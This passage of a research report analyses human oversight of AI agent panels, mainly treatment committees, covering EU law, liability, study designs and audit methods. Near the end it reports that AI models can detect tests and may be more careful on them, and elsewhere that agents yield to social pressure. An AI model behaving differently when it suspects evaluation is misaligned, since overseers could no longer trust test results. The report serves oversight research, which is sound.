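If each judgement takes a fixed ten minutes, the confirmation tree takes 13.5 minutes of physicians' time per plan and the three-physician vote takes almost 24. A hospital with 240 minutes of physicians' time a day could review about 17 plans with the tree, or 10 with the vote. If it has more plans, it has to find more physicians or decide openly which plans will go without a review.

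The right default when the physician misses the deadline depends on how the harm of waiting compares with the harm of a bad treatment. Suppose the panel judges a plan to be good and has an 80% chance of being right. If a bad treatment and a missed good one do equal harm, the plan should go ahead. If a bad operation does ten times as much harm as a missed good one, the plan should wait, because going ahead would require a 91% chance of being right.

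Waiting is therefore a safe default for elective surgery but not for a stroke. In an emergency, the hospital can use the standard treatment that its physicians agreed on beforehand, and review the agents' plan as soon as someone is free. In either case, the hospital should record the plan as "not reviewed" so that it can find out how often human review was missing.

### Can AI help people deliberate?

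AI systems can also support a discussion without taking part in the decision. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members had some information in common, but each also had facts the others lacked. Each member's own information favoured a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew.

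In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could step in to summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members to speak, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It did not have the facts about the candidates, so it could not steer the group towards the right answer. Its messages went to everyone in some groups and privately to each member in others.

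All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (33%), compared with 26 of 46 (57%) with the shared facilitator and the same number with the private one. Groups with the shared facilitator also revealed more of the facts about the best candidate that only one member held, 2.3 on average instead of 1.7.

This is a large improvement, but part of it may come from groups agreeing more often. A group counted as right only if it was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. In some of them, the facilitator may have won over one last member instead of changing what most of the group thought. The experiment also can't show which kind of message helped. Nor can it show the effect of a minimum discussion time, because every group had to talk for at least five minutes.

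On a treatment committee, the facilitator could ask the physician what she saw at the bedside before the agents' opinions dominate the discussion. The facilitator's summaries can leave things out, so the original messages should stay available. The facilitator should not be one of the agents whose plan the committee is judging.

### A design for the treatment panel

A hospital could combine these elements as follows. A physician first records what the patient wants and which options are worth considering. The agents then gather evidence and prepare a plan, and each records a blind verdict on it. The physician receives the original file and the evidence, but not the verdicts. She has ten minutes set aside to record her own judgement and a short reason for it.

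If the plan is easy to reverse, the confirmation tree applies. When the person and the panel agree, their verdict stands, except that a senior physician audits one in ten agreed plans. When they disagree, the senior physician judges the case without knowing who took which side, then decides.

If the plan is hard to reverse, the senior physician always judges it too. The plan goes ahead without a meeting only if both physicians and the panel approve. Any objection leads to a short meeting, where the physicians see all the blind verdicts and an AI facilitator asks each of them for facts that the other may not have. Both physicians must then approve the plan before it goes ahead. Plans that miss their deadline wait, except in emergencies, when the standard treatment begins.

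With the accuracies used above and independent errors, only 1.3 of every 100 bad irreversible plans would go ahead without a meeting, but 55 of every 100 good ones would require a meeting. If half of all plans are good, a fifth are hard to reverse, and each meeting takes both physicians 15 minutes, the design needs about 33 hours of physicians' time per 100 plans, compared with 17 hours for one physician working alone and 40 for the three-physician vote.

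Nobody has tested this combination. The meetings are the least certain part, because no experiment shows how often discussion would lead two physicians and a panel to approve a bad operation. The hospital should therefore plant some flawed plans and keep comparing the blind verdicts with how patients fare. If two physicians who agree turn out to be less reliable than the panel, they should stop overruling it on routine, reversible plans. Their time would do more good on irreversible plans, unusual patients and finding out what each patient wants.

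## What does the law require of the overseer, and who is responsible?

Most of the detailed rules on human oversight in the European Union's AI Act bind the provider and the deployer, not the overseer. The provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For the treatment committee, the provider might be a software company, and the deployer is the hospital. Together, they must enable the physician to oversee the committee.

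### What must the overseer be able to do?

The Act's main oversight rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

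- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system in a safe state

The fourth ability limits which decision rules a committee can use. A physician with one vote in five cannot override four AI agents that agree, so simple majority voting seems incompatible with Article 14 unless someone outside the committee can reverse its decision. A veto lets her stop a plan but not reverse the committee's rejection of one. Giving her the final say satisfies Article 14 most clearly.

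The second ability is the easiest to provide formally. A hospital could display a warning about overreliance on AI on the physician's screen, but she could not tell from the warning which of the panel's verdicts is wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers duties of their own. A deployer such as a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not list time, though "support" could include it.

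A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd with a camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm one in a hundred. If the second person copies the first one's answer, the rate could stay near one in ten. Article 14 doesn't expressly require the second person to judge without seeing the first one's answer.

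The two-person rule also has a wide exception for police, migration, border control and asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act's explanatory *Recital 73* adds that the check should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays, and that one of the two people may be the system's operator.

### When do these duties begin?

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring.

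For AI systems in regulated products, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A treatment panel would probably have until then to comply, because software that recommends treatments is usually a medical device that an outside body must assess. Some systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

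Many mixed committees will never come under Article 14. Corporate investment decisions are not on the list of high-risk uses, so a European company could give an AI system a role like SKAI's without having to meet these duties. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a European version of Maven.

### Do four agents count as one system?

The draft guidelines would stop a hospital from avoiding the rules by dividing the work among several agents so that none makes the decision alone. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and this includes agents that coordinate their actions. Slaughter and May's *A Look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act Guidelines* explains that having a person on the committee doesn't change the classification either, because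 it depends on what the system is for.

According to the law firm Freshfields, a narrow exception covers separable components that do purely procedural or preparatory work. An agent that only converts laboratory values into standard units might qualify. An agent that chooses which records the other agents see probably would not, because its selection can change the decision.

The software industry association BSA objects that the draft would make a supplier's system high-risk merely because another company combined it with high-risk tools. The objection has some merit when a supplier can't know how customers will use its product. But if regulators assessed each agent separately, they could miss the errors that matter most on a committee, such as those all four agents share.

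The European Commission says in draft guidelines that an organisation can take on a provider's obligations if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A hospital that builds a treatment panel from four general-purpose agents could therefore become responsible for the panel's design as well as its use. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

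### How much must she understand, and how long must she have?

Article 14 does not mention discussions among agents. Reading everything they write would often be impractical. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

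But reading only the conclusion is sometimes not enough. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to measure how a group of flies moved when a light was on or off. It should have averaged the results for each fly, but it used just one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check, and the researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had worked. With another group of flies, the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer.

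The duty to explain a system's limitations could help the physician more than a full transcript would. An important limitation of a panel is how often its agents make the same mistake. If the provider reports only each agent's accuracy, the physician may put too much trust in a unanimous verdict. Article 14 doesn't expressly require providers to report how strongly the agents' errors are correlated, but she probably can't interpret a unanimous verdict correctly without knowing this.

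The Act sets no minimum review time. The best argument for reading one into it is that oversight must be effective and suited to the risk. A physician with four minutes for a 3,200-word file can't read it, so the hospital could hardly claim that she can detect anomalies in it. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and a minimum that suits an organ transplant would be far too long for a routine blood test. A court could plausibly find that four minutes was too short in a particular case, but it could not derive a general minimum from the text.

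Technical standards may provide more detail. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias and the independence of reviewers in biometric identification. It was open for public comment until October 2026. Companies don't have to follow such standards, but if the EU formally adopts one, those that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

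The law's effect will also depend on how regulators test compliance. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, a regulator can confirm that the physician has training and an override button, but not that she catches bad plans at her normal workload. A hospital could test this by planting bad plans among the ones she reviews.

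### Can a decision be automated if a person signs it?

A separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a patient treatment would almost certainly have a significant effect in this sense. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, but these are narrower when the decision uses health data.

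The word "solely" seems to exempt any decision that a person signs. The Court of Justice narrowed this apparent exemption in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the bank would be responsible for a decision it could not explain, and SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

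By the same reasoning, a panel's verdict could be an automated decision even if a physician signs it. The cases differ in that the hospital both runs the panel and employs the physician, so the patient already knows whom to ask for an explanation. But a court that looked only at the signature would let any organisation avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

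The Court did not specify how much reliance is too much, and the rate of agreement is a poor guide by itself. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS notes that this rate may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgement.

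A blind judgement, which the physician records before she sees the panel's verdict, would provide better evidence. If she judges 75% of plans correctly, the panel judges 80% correctly and their errors are independent, her blind judgements will match the panel's verdicts on 65% of plans. If she then signs 99% of the verdicts, her own judgement can't explain most of the difference. A hospital that keeps her blind judgements can show which decisions she would have made anyway and which she changed after seeing the panel's verdict.

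The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The deployer should then treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. The EDPS makes clear that this practical advice is not an interpretation of the law, but it fits well with the SCHUFA ruling.

### What makes oversight effective?

Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. The table applies them to the treatment committee.

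| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The system lets the overseer intervene and override it | The physician can approve a plan but can't send it back |
| She has the information she needs to evaluate the decision | She sees the agents' summary but not the scans |
| She has real authority to overrule the system | Her head of department discourages objections |
| Her intentions fit the role | Her bonus depends on how many plans she approves |

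Poland's employment service did not meet the third condition. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

The fourth condition goes beyond the information, time, skill and authority that make review meaningful. The European Commission's research centre ran an experiment with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. An overseer with all the power she needs may therefore still use it for her employer's benefit. A hospital that wants independent review should at least not reward physicians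 for approving plans quickly.

The EDPS also asks organisations to provide enough time for review, but does not specify how much. It recommends that auditors check how much overseers depend on the system, and whether overseers should record a judgement before seeing its output.

### How does Singapore's approach differ?

Singapore relies more on guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. According to a policy brief by Nugteren for the Canadian AI institute Mila, the framework recognises that interacting agents can create risks for a whole system, because one agent's mistake can quickly spread to the others. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for financial firms in November 2025. These cover AI agents and would hold a firm's board and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risks.

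The EU's rules start with a system's purpose, while the proposed Singaporean guidelines start with who runs the firm. The Singaporean approach is useful when no single agent is at fault. Nugteren describes a market crash in which trading algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion within minutes, although no individual system had malfunctioned. Under the guidelines, the managers of each firm would still have to answer for its trading. But a customer treated unfairly by a bank's agents may find guidelines harder to enforce than a legal right such as the one in Article 22.

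### Can an AI system be a company director?

Kazakhstan's financial regulator holds that only a natural person can be a director, which puts SKAI's board seat in doubt.

Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, and so does Germany for the boards of its public companies. British law allows a company to be a director of another company if at least one of the other company's directors is a natural person. An AI system is neither a person nor a company, so it cannot be a director under the British rule either.

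These rules exist for a practical reason. Directors must act with care and put the company's interests before their own. If they fail, a court can order them to pay damages or ban them from running companies. These penalties wouldn't work on an AI system because it has no money or career to lose.

If a court disregarded SKAI's votes, most of the board's decisions would probably stand, since the human members also supported practically everything. In a close vote, however, the validity of the decision could depend on whether SKAI's vote counts. For example, a proposal that four people support and three oppose would pass without SKAI, but would tie if SKAI voted against it.

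A company can avoid this problem by making the AI system an adviser or observer, as International Holding Company did with Aiden Insight. The human directors then remain legally responsible for every decision, even if they always follow the system's advice.

### Who should take the blame?

Suppose a patient dies because the panel recommended a drug her kidneys could not tolerate. The physician is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the approval.

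The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, Elish argues, the nearest person takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Similarly, when an overseer misses an alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system allowed more alerts than she could manage, rather than why she didn't stop the failure.

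A good argument for keeping one named person responsible is that assigning oversight to natural persons creates accountability, a claim Corrêa (2025) identifies in the literature on oversight and fairness. A physician who knows she will have to defend a decision has a reason to read the file. If everyone on a committee is responsible, each member may assume that another has read it.

This argument works only for what the physician can control. The threat of punishment may persuade her to use her ten minutes well, but it can't make her read a 13-minute file in four. It can also make her too cautious. If the hospital punishes her for approving bad plans but not for refusing good ones, her safest course is to refuse everything.

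Blaming the physician also weakens the hospital's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a second reviewer would cost €100,000 a year and prevent €300,000 of harm. If the hospital has to pay for the harm, it saves money by hiring the reviewer. If the physician's insurer pays instead, the hospital saves money by leaving her overloaded.

Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, argue that the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them should share responsibility for oversight. They think oversight needs users, but they would not hold users responsible for supervising systems that nobody designed to be supervised. Builders should make it easy to trace each part of an output to the steps that produced it. Deployers should provide time, training and staff, and decide in advance who can stop an agent, make it repeat its work or inspect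 its records. Before buying a system, they should also secure access to the records of any failure.

This division is fairer than blaming whoever signed, but sharing responsibility can also let everyone avoid it. After the Minab strike, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, while some military staff had expected its software to flag stale intelligence. Each duty therefore needs one clear owner. For the patient who died, the answer would depend on what went wrong:

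- If the agents' summary left out her kidney disease, the provider should answer for it.
- If the summary was accurate but the physician had 60 plans to review that day, the hospital should.
- If she had enough time and the full file but signed without opening it, the responsibility is hers.

European liability law is moving partly in this direction. An EU directive, which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, lets people injured by defective software, including AI systems, claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving it was careless. They must still show that the product was defective, although courts can make this easier when the technology is very complex.

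A claimant would also need records of what the agents wrote, what the physician saw and how long she had to decide. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. That could be too short for cancer treatment, where the harm from a bad decision may take years to appear.

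## What research is needed on oversight of deliberating AI agents, and how could it be done?

No published study appears to combine several language-model agents that deliberate, a trained overseer with the authority to overrule them, a time limit and serious stakes. Researchers have tested each of these parts, but usually only one or two at a time. Nobody knows, for example, how often a physician with four minutes to review each plan would catch an error that four agents had persuaded each other to accept.

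### Which parts do existing studies leave out?

Studies of AI panels mostly leave out the person who must decide whether to follow the panel's advice. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), three councils of four language models deliberated on 100 invented eye cases, but no physician had to decide whether to follow them. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested another clinical panel and warns that fluent but incorrect reasoning could sway clinicians, but no clinicians took part, so the warning remains untested.

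Most studies of physicians using AI advice don't include a panel of AI agents. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians read written cases and decided how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with advice from a single AI model. They took a median of 106 seconds per case. Reading four agents' 800-word opinions would take a physician about eight times as long.

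*First, do NOHARM* (2025) studied AI assistance for physicians and teams of AI models separately, but no physician reviewed an AI team's work. In the randomised study of AI assistance, 101 fully qualified physicians answered six cases each. In another part of the paper, AI models revised or combined each other's answers.

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* studied decisions about real patients. A tumour board discussed 17 patients as usual and reached its decisions before seeing the recommendations of two language models. The board then improved one decision, because one model's recommendations included a follow-up examination that nobody had yet performed. But the two models did not deliberate, and the board had already decided, so the study provides little evidence about how an AI panel's verdict influences people who are still deciding.

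Experiments that put people together with several AI systems have had low stakes. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers could not discuss a case, and Chen and colleagues' groups had no overseer and no right answer to find. Time limits are also more common in studies of a single system. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

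The air campaign against Iran involved trained staff, deadlines and lives at stake, but its review records are secret. AI models can't replace the missing human participants either. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups agreed more than the human groups they were meant to reproduce. A simulation could help researchers prepare an experiment, but it could mislead them about how much people conform.

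### What do the research agendas ask for?

In the summer of 2025, specialists in computing, psychology, law and philosophy met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report what the participants wanted from future research:

- comparisons of different oversight designs
- measurements of AI systems' performance with and without oversight
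- data on overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental load
- interviews and observation alongside the numbers
- safe test environments and long-term evaluation

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns the seminar's discussions into a framework that breaks monitoring into three steps: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. She must then be able to intervene. Separating these steps helps researchers because the same missed error can have several causes. For example, training a physician to read more carefully won't help if the patient's file omits kidney disease.

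The framework also leaves questions open, such as when it is reasonable to make a person responsible for oversight at all. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several agents, and that before deployment, developers may have to restrict what the agents can do. They pose this as a research question and don't propose a particular experiment to settle it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus had over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies. It calls the governance of multi-agent systems a pressing challenge and prioritizes studying how people use agents after deployment and when their oversight changes. It also recommends developing oversight methods that remain reliable when people make systematic errors, and ways to verify oversight that companies have handed to other AI systems.

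All three agendas support studying oversight in real use, over months or years. Such studies are slow and expensive, and a hospital can't ethically give physicians too little time for real patients to study the effects, so a laboratory experiment is the better place to start.

### How could one experiment test the whole arrangement?

Suppose each physician reviews 50 treatment plans that a panel of four agents has recommended. Ten contain a planted error, so the panel is right 80% of the time. The physician can approve or reject each plan. The researchers vary three conditions:

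- **Agreement:** all four agents approve the plan, or three approve and one objects.
- **Time:** the physician has four minutes per plan, or 15.
- **Order:** she records her own judgement before she sees the panel's discussion, or reads the discussion first.

Researchers should prepare a unanimous and a split panel discussion of each plan and randomly assign which one each physician sees. Unanimous and split panels would then advise on the same cases, which they did not do in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. To get both versions, researchers could run the agents many times on each plan and keep real discussions that ended in agreement and others that ended in a split.

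If the dissenting agent names the planted error, the physician may catch it only because someone pointed it out. The agent should therefore object for an unrelated reason in half of the split discussions on flawed plans. Comparing the two halves would show how much dissent helps by providing information and how much by making disagreement acceptable.

Each physician should work under only one time limit, because Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept hurrying after the timers were removed. Each should also keep to one order throughout, so the experiment needs four groups of physicians. Those who judge first need the same total time as the others, or the experiment would confuse the benefit of a blind judgement with the benefit of extra time. Answers could be recorded as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where people chose an answer and stated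 their confidence both before and after reading a debate.

The researchers also need to know that a careful person could find the errors. In the sepsis study, five experts rated every possible decision before the physicians took part. A similar group with unlimited time could confirm that each planted error is harmful and detectable, and that the other plans are sound. Some errors should be quick to check, such as a dose that doesn't fit the patient's weight. Others should be omissions, which people seem to have more trouble noticing.

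NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that planted errors in advice to doctors. The 44 physicians had 20 hours of training in AI and could consult ChatGPT as they worked through six invented cases. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although only about 70% of participants used the chatbot. Training did not remove the problem, but the trial involved only one chatbot and no panel.

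Recorded discussions let researchers show the same material to every physician in a condition, but the physicians can't question the agents. A second experiment could allow questions. Researchers would then have to check whether the agents change their verdict because of a physician's reasons or her rank. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents making an accounting judgement gave way to a superior, peers and an outside reviewer, although the evidence had not changed. They mostly resisted the client's finance chief, who had a stake in the result. If a treatment panel behaves similarly, a physician who is wrong could talk it out of a correct verdict and take its agreement as confirmation.

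### Why isn't accuracy enough?

An overseer may catch more errors either because she has become better at recognising them or because she rejects more plans of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that she forms an impression of how suspicious each plan is, and rejects the plan if this impression passes a threshold. Flawed plans look more suspicious on average, but some sound plans look more suspicious than some flawed ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed analysing human oversight this way in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

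Let H be the share of flawed plans that she rejects (her detection rate), and F the share of sound plans that she rejects (her false alarm rate). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, written here with the inverse bell curve Φ⁻¹:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ × (Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F))

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells flawed plans from sound ones, and is 0 if she can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, describes her threshold for rejecting a plan, and is positive if she needs strong evidence to reject one and negative if she rejects readily.

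Suppose a physician rejects 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. The hospital then tries two remedies, and the table shows one possible result of each. The accuracy figures are for a set of plans in which half are flawed.

| Physician | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 10% | 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After a stern warning about AI errors | 78% | 22% | 78% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
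| After training in how to find errors | 64% | 8% | 78% | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Accuracy rises by the same three points in both cases, but only the training has made her better at spotting errors. The warning has just made her more likely to reject plans. It may still be worthwhile if a bad operation does much more harm than missing a good one, but it would be a poor choice if most plans were sound and each rejection delayed someone's treatment.

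An overseer who does nothing can also score higher on accuracy than one who catches most errors. In the proposed experiment, only one plan in five is flawed, so a physician who approved all 50 unread would be right 80% of the time. The physician who received the warning would catch about eight of the ten errors but be right only 78% of the time.

There is evidence that this problem affects real comparisons. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people given different kinds of AI support can perform similarly but use different thresholds for accepting evidence. When the AI helped people weigh hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, their thresholds stayed close to those of people without AI.

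The same measures can describe how people respond to advice. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI, and counted accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Across their ten datasets, people accepted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time on average. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4, so people were not much better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

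*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the theory to study whether a longer record of an agent's steps makes errors harder for AI overseers to catch or makes the overseers more inclined to reject. The proposed experiment could examine the same question in physicians by giving some of them a full discussion and others a summary.

If a physician catches all ten errors, her d′ cannot be calculated directly, because Φ⁻¹ is infinite at 100%. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of plans. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. But the correction can mislead when there are few flawed plans and many sound ones. With 10 flawed and 40 sound plans, a physician who approves everything would receive a d′ of 0.56, even though she has not distinguished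 the flawed plans from the sound ones. The researchers should therefore estimate sensitivity for whole groups with a statistical model, instead of averaging individual scores.

### How many physicians would it take?

Suppose that physicians with enough time catch 60% of planted errors, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 45% when time is short. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). If every judgement were independent, the number needed in each group would be

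n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.45 and p is their average, 0.525. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. The result is 173 judgements per group.

Ten judgements from one physician are not independent, because a careful physician tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation between judgements by the same person is 0.1, the researchers have to multiply the required number of judgements by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs 329 judgements, or 33 physicians.

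Only the flawed plans count towards this number, since a sound plan contains no error to detect. The next table shows how the requirements change if one plan in five is flawed.

| Flawed plans per physician | Judgements of flawed plans per group | Physicians per group | All plans per physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | 173 | 5 |
| 5 | 243 | 49 | 25 |
| 10 | 329 | 33 | 50 |
| 20 | 502 | 26 | 100 |

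Increasing the number of flawed plans per physician from ten to 20 doubles each physician's work but reduces each group by only seven physicians. If recruitment is easy, five flawed plans each may be the better choice. Comparing the two time limits would then take 98 physicians and about 390 hours of reviewing, compared with 66 physicians and more than 520 hours with ten.

Researchers can use the same physicians to compare judging first with reading the panel first, because half of each time group would use each order. With ten flawed plans, 68 physicians would fill four equal groups of 17. Testing whether a blind judgement helps *more* when time is short would require about four times as many physicians, or roughly 260, to detect a 15-point difference in its benefit between the two time groups. Several hospitals would probably have to run that experiment together.

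The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the researchers should check it with a small pilot study. At 0.2, each group would need 49 physicians instead of 33. The researchers should also draw the flawed plans from a large pool, because a result based on the same ten errors might not hold for others. *First, do NOHARM* spread its 606 responses over 100 cases so that each physician could receive a different selection.

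### What can a laboratory not show?

Errors in the experiment are common, and the physicians know they are being tested. In a hospital with a good panel, perhaps one plan in 200 would contain a serious error. A physician would have to review about 2,000 plans to see ten such errors, which would take 133 hours at four minutes per plan. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Physicians would therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work than in the experiment, though comparisons between arrangements may still hold.

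A few days of testing also can't show how skills change over months. Gaube and colleagues point to research on colonoscopy as evidence that AI use can erode expertise, even in safety-critical work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and keeping them in practice at the underlying work, but do not test whether this is enough. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning some physicians to spend one week a month writing plans without the panel, and measuring all physicians' unaided judgement every three months.

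Effects can fade over time as well as grow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges at first changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. An experiment that ended after the first few weeks would have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

Real accountability is just as hard to reproduce in an experiment, where a physician never has to explain a death to a family or defend herself in court. In real practice, that responsibility could make her read more carefully. It could also make her follow the panel, if she expects a mistake shared with four agents to be easier to defend than one made against their advice.

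### How could a hospital test oversight in practice?

A hospital could begin by withholding the panel's verdicts from its physicians while they decide as usual. It would then learn how often the panel and the physicians disagree, without exposing any patient to the panel's mistakes. The head and neck tumour board similarly decided first, although it saw the advice before treatment began.

Once physicians use the panel, the hospital can plant test cases among the real ones. If a physician reviews 18 plans a day for 220 days a year, and one in 100 is a test, she would see about 40 test cases a year. Reviewing them would take her nine hours at full reading speed. This would leave her less time for real patients, so the hospital should plant no more test cases than it needs.

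The test patients must be fictional, and the software must stop an approved test plan from reaching a pharmacy or a ward. Physicians should know in advance that the hospital uses test cases, but not which cases are tests, and should learn the result soon after each decision. The cases should include both flawed plans and sound plans that look suspicious. Otherwise a physician could pass by rejecting anything unusual.

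Using the results to punish individuals would be unwise. If a physician catches 24 of 40 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 45% to 75%. Punishment could also raise her detection rate just by making her reject more plans. The results are more useful for comparing workloads, displays and decision rules across a department.

Audits of real decisions can find problems that nobody thought to plant. An auditor who examines only the physician's overrides will learn how many were justified but will miss the errors she approved, so the audit also needs a random sample of approved plans. The auditors should judge each plan before they learn what she decided. The EDPS defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive effect on outcomes, so the hospital should also follow what happened to the patients. However, nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under a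 plan the physician rejected, and this gap in the data is difficult to fill.

Good records make such audits easier. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores the evidence available at each stage of a case and the probability the AI gave each option. Reviewers could go back through a missed diagnosis step by step, as hospitals already do in meetings about deaths and complications. The evaluation used past cases, so we don't yet know how clinicians would use the record or what reviewing it would cost.

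A hospital can compare logs of review time with the share of planted errors that physicians catch. If that share falls on days when physicians spend less than five minutes per plan, the hospital has a reason to reduce the caseload. The comparison doesn't prove that haste causes the missed errors, because busy days may also bring more difficult patients. A fairer test is to introduce a caseload limit in one department after another, in random order, until every department has it. During the rollout, the hospital can compare departments that have the limit with those still waiting.

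Such logs are also a form of workplace surveillance. The hospital should record only what it needs, such as when a physician opened and signed a file. It should also tell staff when it will delete the data and who can see the data until then.

Finally, agents may behave differently when they suspect a test. According to the Singapore Consensus, AI models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. Test cases should therefore resemble real files as closely as possible, including missing pages and typing errors. The hospital should also compare how the agents discuss test cases and real patients, because if they are more careful with the tests, the results will make the panel's everyday work look safer than it is.
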